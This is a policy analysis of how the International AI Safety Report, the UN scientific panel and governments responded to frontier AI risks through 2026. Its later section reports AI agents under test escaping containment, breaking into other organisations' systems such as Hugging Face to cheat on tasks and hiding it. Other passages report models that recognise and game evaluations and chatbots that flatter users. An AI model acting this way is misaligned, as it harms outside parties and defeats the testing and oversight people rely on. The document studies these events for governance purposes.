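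The officials also note that AI progress by 2030 could slow, continue or accelerate dramatically. They write that this uncertainty shows a further need for developers, researchers and policymakers "to adopt appropriate risk management practices". This goes slightly beyond reporting evidence and into advice, which leans towards acting before the evidence is complete. They don't say which practices are appropriate or commit Australia to any of them.

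Panel members are supposed to share the findings at home, and a page like this at least does that. Kenya also kept its nominee. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, covered the report's release at Daystar University and explained both sides of the evidence dilemma, but didn't mention any plan by the Kenyan government to act on the report.

### China, which the report cites

China's nominee in July 2025 was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Before the New Delhi summit, the state-run China Daily covered a Washington seminar on the report's second edition, publishing *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026) four days after the seminar.

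Xu's main theme was the "urgent need for stronger international coordination", which she attributed to both the report and the speakers. The report describes risks that cross borders, since people in one country use systems that a company built in another. But a call for coordination is a policy position, and the report contains none, as Xu noted further down. The theme suits Beijing, which has long argued for international cooperation on AI. The more than 30 countries and organisations involved nominated only the members of the advisory panel, though Xu wrote that they had nominated or supported the 100-odd experts.

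Her article does not mention that the United States had just dropped off the list of countries with nominees, although a Chinese newspaper could easily have made this point.

Xu quoted the report's warning that nobody can recall open-weight models after release, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that their misuse is harder to prevent and trace. In the next paragraph, she listed Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI as advances that had narrowed the gap with the leading closed models to less than a year in some cases. Both statements come from the report, and she did not connect them, but together they mean that Chinese companies make some of the most capable models to which the warning applies.

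According to Xu, the report also highlighted voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies and China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, an official guide from 2025 that classifies risks and sets out countermeasures for each stage of an AI system's life. The framework, like the report, covers risks and then safeguards, but this structure is common in safety engineering. Bengio's team cited the framework as an example of what governments are doing, which doesn't show that the report influenced Chinese policy. Showing that would require a later version of the framework to name the report or adopt something distinctive from it.

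Chinese researchers have engaged more with the report's contents than the state press has. Four of the 14 members of the Singapore Consensus's steering committee work at Tsinghua University or at AI laboratories in Shanghai. Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Ant Group and a research academy under China's industry ministry sent contributors. The 2026 edition makes the safety of open-weight models a priority and recommends testing, before a model is released, what it could do if someone deliberately retrained it for harm. No contributor is listed as affiliated with DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, two of the developers that Xu praised.

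## The United Nations scientific panel and the comparison with climate science

India, Singapore and China could nominate advisers to the International AI Safety Report because the project began with the countries invited to Bletchley Park. Of the UN's 193 member states, 164 have no nominee on the report's Expert Advisory Panel. In August 2025, while Bengio's team was preparing the second edition, the UN General Assembly created another scientific panel on AI, and every member state had a say in it.

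### Why governments wanted a second assessment

An advisory body to UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a UN panel in 2024, and governments committed to it that September in the Global Digital Compact. The plan can't have been a reaction to the report's first full edition, which had not yet been published, though the interim version had.

Representation was the main reason for creating the UN panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said AI would bring its benefits only if international rules ensured fair access, and that developing countries had to be fully included in shaping those rules. Denmark, speaking for the EU, gave a more institutional reason, saying that the resolution sent "a strong signal to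 the world" that the UN was still relevant to fast-moving technology.

The UN panel later gave its own reasons in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), calling other groups' assessments valuable but limited by "geographical mandate, sectoral perspective or lack of continuity". The passage doesn't name the International AI Safety Report, but the description partly fits it. One government runs the report's secretariat, its second edition concentrates on emerging risks, and nobody has announced who will produce a third.

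### How the members were chosen, and the American vote

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted on 26 August 2025, established a panel of 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add shorter briefs on particular subjects. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are excluded. Military AI is outside the panel's remit.

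The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where the panel presents its findings and governments discuss what to do. This separates scientists from politics more clearly than the International AI Safety Report does, because the report has no meeting of its own and depends on each summit's host to include it in the program.

The General Assembly adopted the AI resolution without a vote. The United States did not demand one, though it was evidently willing to stand alone that day. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and lost by 114 to 1.

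The General Assembly appointed the panel six months later. Guterres had proposed 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The list was approved by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 member states did not vote. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

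The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel can't regulate, and its mandate doesn't let it recommend regulation, so her objection makes more sense as a worry about what the Dialogue might become.

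Two other governments raised more practical concerns. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained, saying that Russia's candidate had close links to state institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. Britain asked the new members to agree and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. The International AI Safety Report, which Britain runs, has had such rules since February 2024.

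The General Assembly's appointees to the UN panel included two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. The United States voted against the whole list nine days after the report's second edition appeared without an American nominee on its advisory panel. UN panel members don't represent their governments, so the panel kept its American scientists despite the vote. The report's advisory panel, however, lost its American seat as soon as the US government declined to be named.

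### What the UN panel found

The members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa said at the launch that the panel had written the report in about a month and a half, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript.

The UN panel reports that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. It also says that AI agents make testing harder and that outside evaluators mostly see the data developers choose to share. Its members share the International AI Safety Report's concern about models that recognise when they are being tested.

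The members are blunt about loss of control. They write that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They are more careful about biological weapons. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise required, but the members say that scientists still poorly understand how large the danger is.

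Much of the rest of the panel's report covers subjects that the International AI Safety Report had dropped or treated briefly. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, and China has 15%. AI developers serve only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. The panel also links chatbots that flatter their users to severe mental health crises, including deaths. On jobs, it cites an American study that found a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect. It concludes that research does not yet allow a clear answer.

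The UN panel adopted the report's phrase "evidence dilemma", but its executive summary mentions the danger of waiting too long and omits the danger of acting too early. A minister who read only the summary would take the dilemma as an argument for acting soon. Ressa mentioned the second danger at the launch, when she said that policy also fails "when it acts without" evidence.

The members also write elsewhere that agentic AI "demands action" and that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems. Neither phrase proposes a particular law, but both are more prescriptive than the International AI Safety Report usually is, and they weaken the claim that their document prescribes nothing.

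Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from different countries had to agree on them. That is her impression of the drafting rather than a measurement. According to the UN panel's disclaimer, members broadly agree with the text but need not endorse every point.

At the launch, the UN also somewhat exaggerated how new the assessment was. The United Nations (2026) announced "the first global, independent scientific assessment" of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. That is defensible if "global" means created by all the UN's members and if opportunities count as much as risks. Guterres went further in remarks quoted by UN News (2026): "We can no longer say we did not know." Governments with a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel already had little basis for saying so, because they had received the first full edition of the International AI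 Safety Report 17 months earlier. The UN panel also cites the second edition, for example on how far assurance of safety depends on developers' goodwill.

### What the powers said in Geneva

Bengio and Ressa presented the findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* gives higher figures of over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries.

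The United States took part in the Dialogue, although it had called it an overreach in February. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes its participation as working-level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, an attendee's account, reports that she also said companies often understand AI's development better than governments do and should help shape standards. The UN panel, by contrast, wanted independent assessment because companies know so much more than anyone else.

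The EU gave the UN panel its clearest support. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, said a credible and independent scientific baseline was needed and warned against a race to the bottom. But the Commission had left the International AI Safety Report out of the final Code of Practice a year earlier, so his remarks in Geneva do not guarantee that it will cite such a baseline.

China's ambassador, Jia Guide, spoke on "Bridging AI Divides", according to *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In February China had asked the UN panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own skills and infrastructure) as a "core issue". Later in July China gathered 29 signatures in Shanghai for its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

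At a closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues held on 23 July, participants said that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) now appear in Chinese AI law and are influencing how officials track risks. If so, this would be the strongest sign yet that the report has shaped Chinese policy, because the three-part scheme is more distinctive than any single risk on the list. But the speakers are anonymous, and the summary doesn't identify the law. Until someone does, this counts as action that matches the report without citing it.

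Other governments shared the Chinese diplomats' priorities. Before the Dialogue, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, in which governments ranked capacity-building first while most other groups ranked safety first. Bengio said that member states had asked many questions about the AI divide and sovereignty at a General Assembly session in June. The UN panel may be more salient to most governments than the report, in Cash and colleagues' terms, because the panel answers the questions they ask.

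### The two bodies compared

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A 2023 summit statement; no legal basis and no fixed end | A General Assembly resolution; members' terms end in February 2029 |
| Scope | Since 2026, mainly emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
| Who picks the people | The Chair chooses the writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members; the General Assembly appoints them |
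| Who controls the text | The Chair, after comments from advisers | The 40 members, by broad consensus |
| What governments commit to | Nothing beyond a nominee, who shares the findings at home | Nothing; they hear the findings at the Dialogue |
| Who supports it | The British government, with Mila | A UN secretariat, with gifts from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |

The UN panel's members say its scientific character should make its findings "resilient to political cycles". Its mandate is firmer than the report's in one respect, because no single government can end it. But the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the arrangement when it reviews it at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. The UN must also run the secretariat within existing resources, so it depends on donors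 for any other funding.

Views differ on whether the UN panel helps the International AI Safety Report. Bengio's team has the most favorable view, treating the panel as a complement that can cover the broader subjects. Participants in the July discussion held by Tanner and colleagues largely agreed. They saw different international meetings converging on the same risks, partly because the safety report and the UN panel's document both describe them. Several thought the panel's findings had moved the UN debate beyond capacity-building and into safety.

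The two documents also overlap. Both cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, job losses, deepfakes and models that deceive their testers, and both find that risk management lags behind. In the UN's summary of the February debate, no government complained of duplication, but the United States objected to the UN doing this work at all.

Agreement between the two counts for less than it would if different people had written them. Bengio leads both, and Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the report, sits on the UN panel. Amandeep Singh Gill, who represented the UN on the Expert Advisory Panel, coordinates the new panel's secretariat. Still, the General Assembly appointed 38 members besides the two co-chairs, including scientists from Russia, Iran and Ethiopia, which have no nominee to the report. Bengio would have found it difficult to impose his views on all of them, particularly in a text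 that needed broad agreement.

A week after the launch, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the UN panel's preliminary report does not establish the panel's independence. Staff from several UN agencies served as rapporteurs, and UN officials manage the secretariat, though the drafting staff take instructions on content only from the panel's members. The International AI Safety Report has a similar weakness because its secretariat is British.

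So far, less evidence supports the idea that the UN is drawing support away from the report. The 29 countries named in the second edition kept their nominees even after the UN panel was formally established. A third edition will test that support, because governments that already pay for one assessment will have to decide whether to help with another, and both bodies will want much of Bengio's time. If the UN panel's first comprehensive report, due in May 2027, covers frontier risks in as much depth as the International AI Safety Report, a finance ministry could reasonably ask why it needs both. The UN panel's preliminary version covers them in less depth, and its discussion of loss of control, for example, is far shorter.

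### How climate scientists get governments to sign

In 2023, Rishi Sunak named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as the inspiration for the International AI Safety Report. Bengio cites the panel more as a warning. He told reporters in July that truth "gets distorted" when it mixes with preferences, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. He said that people who had seen that wrangling had advised the UN to keep science and policy apart.

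The UN's weather and environment agencies founded the IPCC in 1988 to review published research on climate change without recommending policy. Its scientists write chapters that run to thousands of pages. Delegates from the member governments then meet the lead authors, usually for about a week, to approve a short summary for policymakers line by line. A sentence passes only when no government still objects, so governments can soften or delete a finding, but the authors can reject a change that the chapters do not support.

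Governments have used this power often. In 1995 the authors proposed saying that the evidence suggested an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted, and after long argument the governments settled on "discernible". In 2014 governments removed a breakdown of emissions by countries' income from a summary, although it stayed in the full report.

In return, a minister whose delegate approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it as the opinion of activists. Ministers can dismiss either AI document that way, because they don't have to approve anything in it.

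### What approval was worth in Washington

US President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that limited rich countries' emissions, in March 2001. His administration then asked the US National Academy of Sciences to check the IPCC's conclusions, and the academy broadly agreed with them. Bush did not return to Kyoto, but his officials stayed in the IPCC and in 2007 approved a summary that attributed most of the recent warming to human emissions with over 90% confidence. By then the administration was disputing climate policy more than the science.

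In October 2018, Donald Trump's first administration let through an IPCC summary on warming of 1.5°C but declared that this did not imply endorsement of the findings. Two months later, at a UN climate conference in Poland, it joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in blocking governments from "welcoming" the same document.

In Trump's second term, the administration kept its officials away from an IPCC meeting in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention. Less than four weeks later, the second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out without an American nominee, which lends some weight to the view that the refusal was part of a general retreat from international bodies.

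Scientific findings influenced American policy for longer when they were built into law. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency, drawing partly on IPCC assessments, formally determined that greenhouse gases endanger public health. That determination supported federal limits on emissions and remained in place through Trump's first term. The agency did not repeal it until February 2026, after a formal process that opponents could challenge in court. The United States needed no such process to decline to name an adviser to the International AI Safety Report.

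### What carries over to AI

The lesson from climate science that applies best to AI is the case for putting findings into domestic decisions. California's committee analysis and the EU's binding duties will probably do more to keep a risk on the agenda than another signature at a summit, because a later government has to amend a law in public. The climate record also suggests that scientists can continue to take part in international assessments after their government withdraws. American universities and scientific societies organised their own nominations to the IPCC in 2025, and Kumar and Palmer sit on the UN's AI panel regardless of the US government's view of it.

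The evidence in the two fields is much harder to compare. Climate scientists have instrument records going back more than a century and a physical theory that explains them. The IPCC's sixth round of assessments lasted from 2015 to 2023, and the basic picture did not change in that time. The figures in the UN's preliminary report on AI ran only to May, and Ressa said in July that this already felt "like a while ago". If governments spent months arguing about a sentence on what AI models can do, it might no longer be true by the time they approved it.

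AI companies hold much of the evidence about their models, whereas public agencies collect most climate measurements. If governments had to approve the text line by line, the United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers are based, would in effect have a veto. An American delegate could hold up a sentence about the safeguards on American models, and a Chinese delegate could hold up one about the misuse of open-weight models. Oil exporters have been able to do the same in the IPCC, but thousands of independent measurements supported the findings they diluted. Outsiders would find it much harder to correct a softened sentence about a model that only its developer can inspect.

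At the July launch, an AFP reporter asked whether any of this mattered, since the IPCC had spent decades explaining the science and it "didn't work". Bengio answered that the Dialogue exists to find agreement on policy and that scientists, including himself, speak up outside the panel. His answer relies heavily on a forum with one session left. It might help if governments negotiated and approved a page of findings at the Dialogue, short enough to revise every year, and left the full text to the scientists. The United States would probably stay out of that too, but the other governments would have endorsed something more definite than a list of nominees.

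## Governments after the AI agent incidents of 2026

From July 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents they were testing had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. Governments had spent most of the previous year and a half talking about investment and adoption, but by September more than 20 leaders were calling for control of frontier AI.

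These months are the best test so far of whether the report mattered, because governments suddenly needed the kind of evidence it contains, and several publicly explained what had influenced them.

### What the February edition had anticipated

Bengio and colleagues wrote in the second edition that reliable pre-deployment safety testing "has become harder to conduct" because more models could recognise a test and "exploit loopholes in evaluations".

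The agents did something similar on a larger scale. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September, says they escaped containment "to cheat on assigned tasks" while trying to avoid detection. This closely fits the February warning, except that Bengio's team had worried about tests missing a danger that would then appear after release. In July the harm happened during testing and fell on an outside organisation. The warning gave developers good reason to design better tests, but less reason to check that an agent couldn't escape from one.

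The edition was more reassuring about loss of control, since it judged that AI systems still lacked the necessary capabilities. Whether the incidents disprove that depends on the definition. If an agent escapes a test and its developer then shuts it down, the incident does not meet the report's definition, because someone regained control. Others use the phrase more loosely. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, covered 80 "loss-of-control incidents", according to *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026).

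The edition also reported that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. An official who remembered that figure would have been surprised to hear, seven months later, of agents that, in Bengio's words, "autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks".

### September at the United Nations

On 16 September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality. He pointed to the UN's own scientific panel as a source of evidence on AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

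Five days later Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an open letter at UN headquarters. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text and 22 signatories, who represent 20 countries and the European Commission. They made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
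- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to scientific expertise.
- UN member states should explore an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and bring governments together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

The leaders gave two reasons. AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", and scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. The leaders mentioned neither the report nor the UN panel in their letter. Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he and Stubb were responding to concerns from AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). In the grading used here,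 the letter counts as matching action without citation.

Norway has no nominee on the report's Expert Advisory Panel, and Finland is represented only by the EU's nominee. Of the 20 countries that signed, 10 have their own nominee. This means about a third of the panel's 29 countries signed, compared with one in sixteen of the other UN members. But the panel's countries were already more involved in AI policy than most, which could explain the difference by itself. Britain, France, Japan, India and China all have nominees but were not among the first signatories.

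The request for mandatory testing came seven months after Bengio's team warned that such tests were becoming less reliable. Better access for independent evaluators would help when a company withholds information, but not when a model recognises the test. The proposed institution would face the same problem. Støre compared it with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can weigh nuclear material, but an inspector would need a test that an AI model can't game to know whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. The letter did not define those thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, and it is not binding.

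Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the leaders had misidentified the problem, because people are losing control of the companies, not of the technology. He thought a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking. He also thought the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' reckless behaviour.

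US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar point on the same day, telling CNBC that responsibility for the Hugging Face incident lay with the company's management and not with a group of AI agents, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. Both men were partly right, since a company chooses how securely to run its tests. But to prevent such incidents, managers need to know when their models are likely to misbehave, a scientific question that the report covers.

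The UN panel published its first short brief, about the loss of human control, on the day Stubb and Støre launched their letter. Its members wrote that the July incident showed agents setting their own goals, knowingly breaking safety instructions and hiding it. They also found that basic cyber security had been neglected, Lianhe Zaobao reports. They did not predict that AI would eventually escape control. Drawing on aviation and nuclear power, they recommended several layers of protection, such as limiting an agent's tools, logging its activity and being able to cut it off.

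Guterres welcomed the brief and the letter in a single statement and encouraged outside experts to work with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The panel had published its analysis about two months after the incident, sooner than a yearly report can.

Bengio addressed the Security Council two days later. He relied on the incidents, which he called "well documented and validated by many independent experts", and on the companies' admission that their products pose catastrophic risks. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) identifies him as co-chair of the UN panel, but in the speech he mentioned neither that panel nor the report he had chaired for almost three years.

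He may have left the report out to protect it. He asked the council for licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance and a rule that developers must show independent experts that a system is safe to train. He also named concentration of power as one of three global threats. If he had cited the report, governments might have read these views as its conclusions. But the February passage on testing would have supported his case without implying that the report endorsed any policy, and there may not be another chance to quote it to the Security Council.

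The heads of two of the companies spoke at the same meeting. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. This requirement resembles one of the report's two ways of easing the evidence dilemma. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted a way for states to verify what frontier models can do.

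### Washington's own arrangements

President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026) called the White House and its allies "lonely" in insisting that development must accelerate without governments setting ground rules, in a 25 September opinion piece titled *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*. She noted that Trump's position contrasted even with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's.

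This description was no longer entirely accurate within weeks. Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Compulsory reports would supply some of the data that Bengio's team had found lacking, but the break-in at Hugging Face is enough to explain the new requirement.

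The Telegraph reported two days later that the administration had withdrawn its request that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic stop giving Britain's AISI new models before release. The request had been in line with earlier policy. In June, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, Trump had told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models on national security grounds.

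The reversal matters to the report as well as to Britain, because AISI publishes some of its test results, which the report can then cite. If AISI lost early access to American models, the next edition would depend more on what the developers choose to disclose. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' request for comment, so it's unclear whether the incidents, British diplomacy or the companies changed the administration's mind.

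That autumn the White House also agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel with China, and reached an accord with six AI companies. Washington was willing to exchange warnings with its main rival but declined to join its allies in a similar arrangement. This is understandable, because an emergency channel requires less shared science than joint model testing. Two governments can run a channel without agreeing on how likely an emergency is, whereas a group that tests models together has to agree on methods and on what counts as dangerous.

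### France changes its position

The leaders' statement from the 2025 summit, which France hosted, mentioned neither the report nor any of the severe risks in it. France did not at first return to those risks when it took over the G7 presidency in 2026. At the G7 summit in Evian from 15 to 17 June, President Macron pressed for wider access to American models, including Anthropic's Mythos. He said nobody would buy American AI if they feared that Washington could switch it off at any moment. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access and asked officials to study AI's effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to Japan Today.

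France's requests changed after the incidents. Anne Le Hénanff, its minister for digital technologies, held meetings of G7 ministers in September and October. She sought commitments to a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information on risks and incidents.

She later told the French Senate that the effort failed because the United States wanted to act in its own way. It would not join a statement with the other six countries and asked them to wait for its assessment. Politico Europe reported her account, which UA.News relayed in *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026).

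An anonymous White House official told Politico that the French proposal was a vaguely defined framework and that the administration feared unnecessary bureaucracy. The administration already had Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which brought together government and industry to speed up innovation and the safe deployment of models.

The complaint about bureaucracy has some merit, because the international network of AI institutes, which includes the United States, already does similar work that a new group might have repeated. The complaint about vagueness is harder to judge. The summary France published on 20 October was vague, referring only to considering closer coordination and a possible group. But France wrote it after failing to get a joint statement, so the wording may be as much a result of the American refusal as a reason for it. The reference to the Super Intelligence Force doesn't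 answer the French request, because an American body won't necessarily tell the French or Japanese government about an incident at an American company.

France planned to resume the talks in December, but no outcome appears to be public yet. Le Hénanff said that in the meantime she would pursue the idea in Europe through INESIA, France's institute for evaluating AI, and Inria, its public research institute for digital science.

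On 9 November, Macron also convened a smaller group of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, including Bengio, mostly by video. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The table compares it with the statement from the 2025 summit. Details of the new commitments come from ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), and the signatories from Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

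| | Paris statement, February 2025 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | False or manipulated information | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse; loss of control |
| Testing | None proposed | A common framework for evaluation, with non-sensitive results in a public repository |
| Incidents | Not mentioned | Early warnings and notification of serious incidents; secure channels for whistleblowers |
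| Companies | Leaders "note" earlier voluntary commitments | Companies promise outside testing and ways to shut models down |
| Signatories | 58 states and two international organisations | Six countries and ten companies, with research groups in support |
| United States | Did not sign | Did not sign, though Bessent took part |

Macron secured a much more specific text, but nearly all the governments withheld their support. The six countries that signed were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and all except France had signed the letter in September. Google, Meta and China did not sign. The signatories also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm. The European Commission had withdrawn its own proposal on that subject during the 2025 Paris summit.

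The French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. The Élysée's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

Hugging Face was one of the companies that signed, endorsing evaluations that cover loss of control. It had objected in 2024 to the priorities of the EU's draft code, and had since been the target of the best-known incident.

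The Élysée text lists earlier work that it credits with preparing the ground, including the G7's Hiroshima process, the company commitments made in Seoul, the Security Council meeting and the September letter. The list does not include the International AI Safety Report or the 2025 Paris summit.

France's change of position is real, but it also serves French interests. A G7 testing group would have given French evaluators access to American models, which is close to what Macron had wanted in June for other reasons. The signatories present safety as the foundation for "safe adoption", the argument Chappaz had made in the report's first foreword, so Macron could sign without giving up his hopes for growth.

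Several governments came to the November meeting without signing. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on evaluating risk but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise. Three days later Britain and Norway agreed that AISI would share its testing and evaluation practice with AI Norway, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway was one of the governments behind the September letter, but Britain was not among the first to sign either text. The EU sent no official representative to Macron's meeting, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

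### Whether events did this alone

The simplest explanation of this record is that the incidents led governments to act and the report was irrelevant. The timing strongly supports this. The G7 leaders met in June, four months after the second edition came out, and asked for studies of financial stability and jobs. Three months later some of the same leaders, including Canada's and Germany's, were demanding control of frontier AI, although Bengio's team had published no new edition in between. The reasons governments gave also fit this explanation, as does the fact that Norway, which has no nominee, helped lead the effort.

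A rival explanation is that the report had prepared governments for the incidents. When they happened, officials already had names for the problem and institutions to turn to, so they did not have to invent a response in eight weeks. The September letter and the Paris Call do read like the work of people who knew the field, but almost everything in them also has an older or separate source, which makes it hard to attribute their content to the report.

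| What governments turned to | In the report | Older or separate source |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control as a danger | A section in both editions | The Bletchley declaration of 2023 |
| Testing before release | Covered, with a warning about reliability | Company promises at Bletchley |
| Capability thresholds | Described as one way to ease the evidence dilemma | Company commitments in Seoul, 2024 |
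| Reporting of serious incidents | Notes the lack of systematic data | The EU's AI Act |
| AISI | Hosts the secretariat | Britain set it up after the Bletchley summit |
| The UN panel | Described as a complement | The UN's Global Digital Compact, 2024 |

These ideas came out of a wider effort that began around Bletchley and also produced the report and AISI, so it is too strong to say that the report supplied them. The report may still have kept them in use during the two years when summits ignored them. Officials in countries such as Canada, Singapore and the Netherlands who had commented on drafts about loss of control plausibly needed less explanation in July than officials who had never heard the term, but nobody has documented this.

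The incidents probably determined when governments acted and how many joined in, while the content of their actions came from work that experts and officials had been doing since 2023. It is unknown how much of that content reached governments through the report, though several kinds of evidence would help answer the question.

Stubb's and Støre's offices must have had background papers for the September letter. The report had a part in the letter if those papers quote the February edition on testing, but probably didn't if they contain only accounts of the incidents and messages from the companies. If France's first draft for a testing group dates from before July, the incidents did not prompt the idea. Ministries in the ten signatory countries with nominees could say whether they asked their nominees for advice over the summer, and the report's secretariat might also know.

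The International AI Safety Report's influence could be easier to trace in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. If Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint relies on SB 53, the link would run from the report through the California Report and SB 53 to the lawsuit. But SB 53's duty to report a loss of control is narrow, so the case may rest mainly on other laws.
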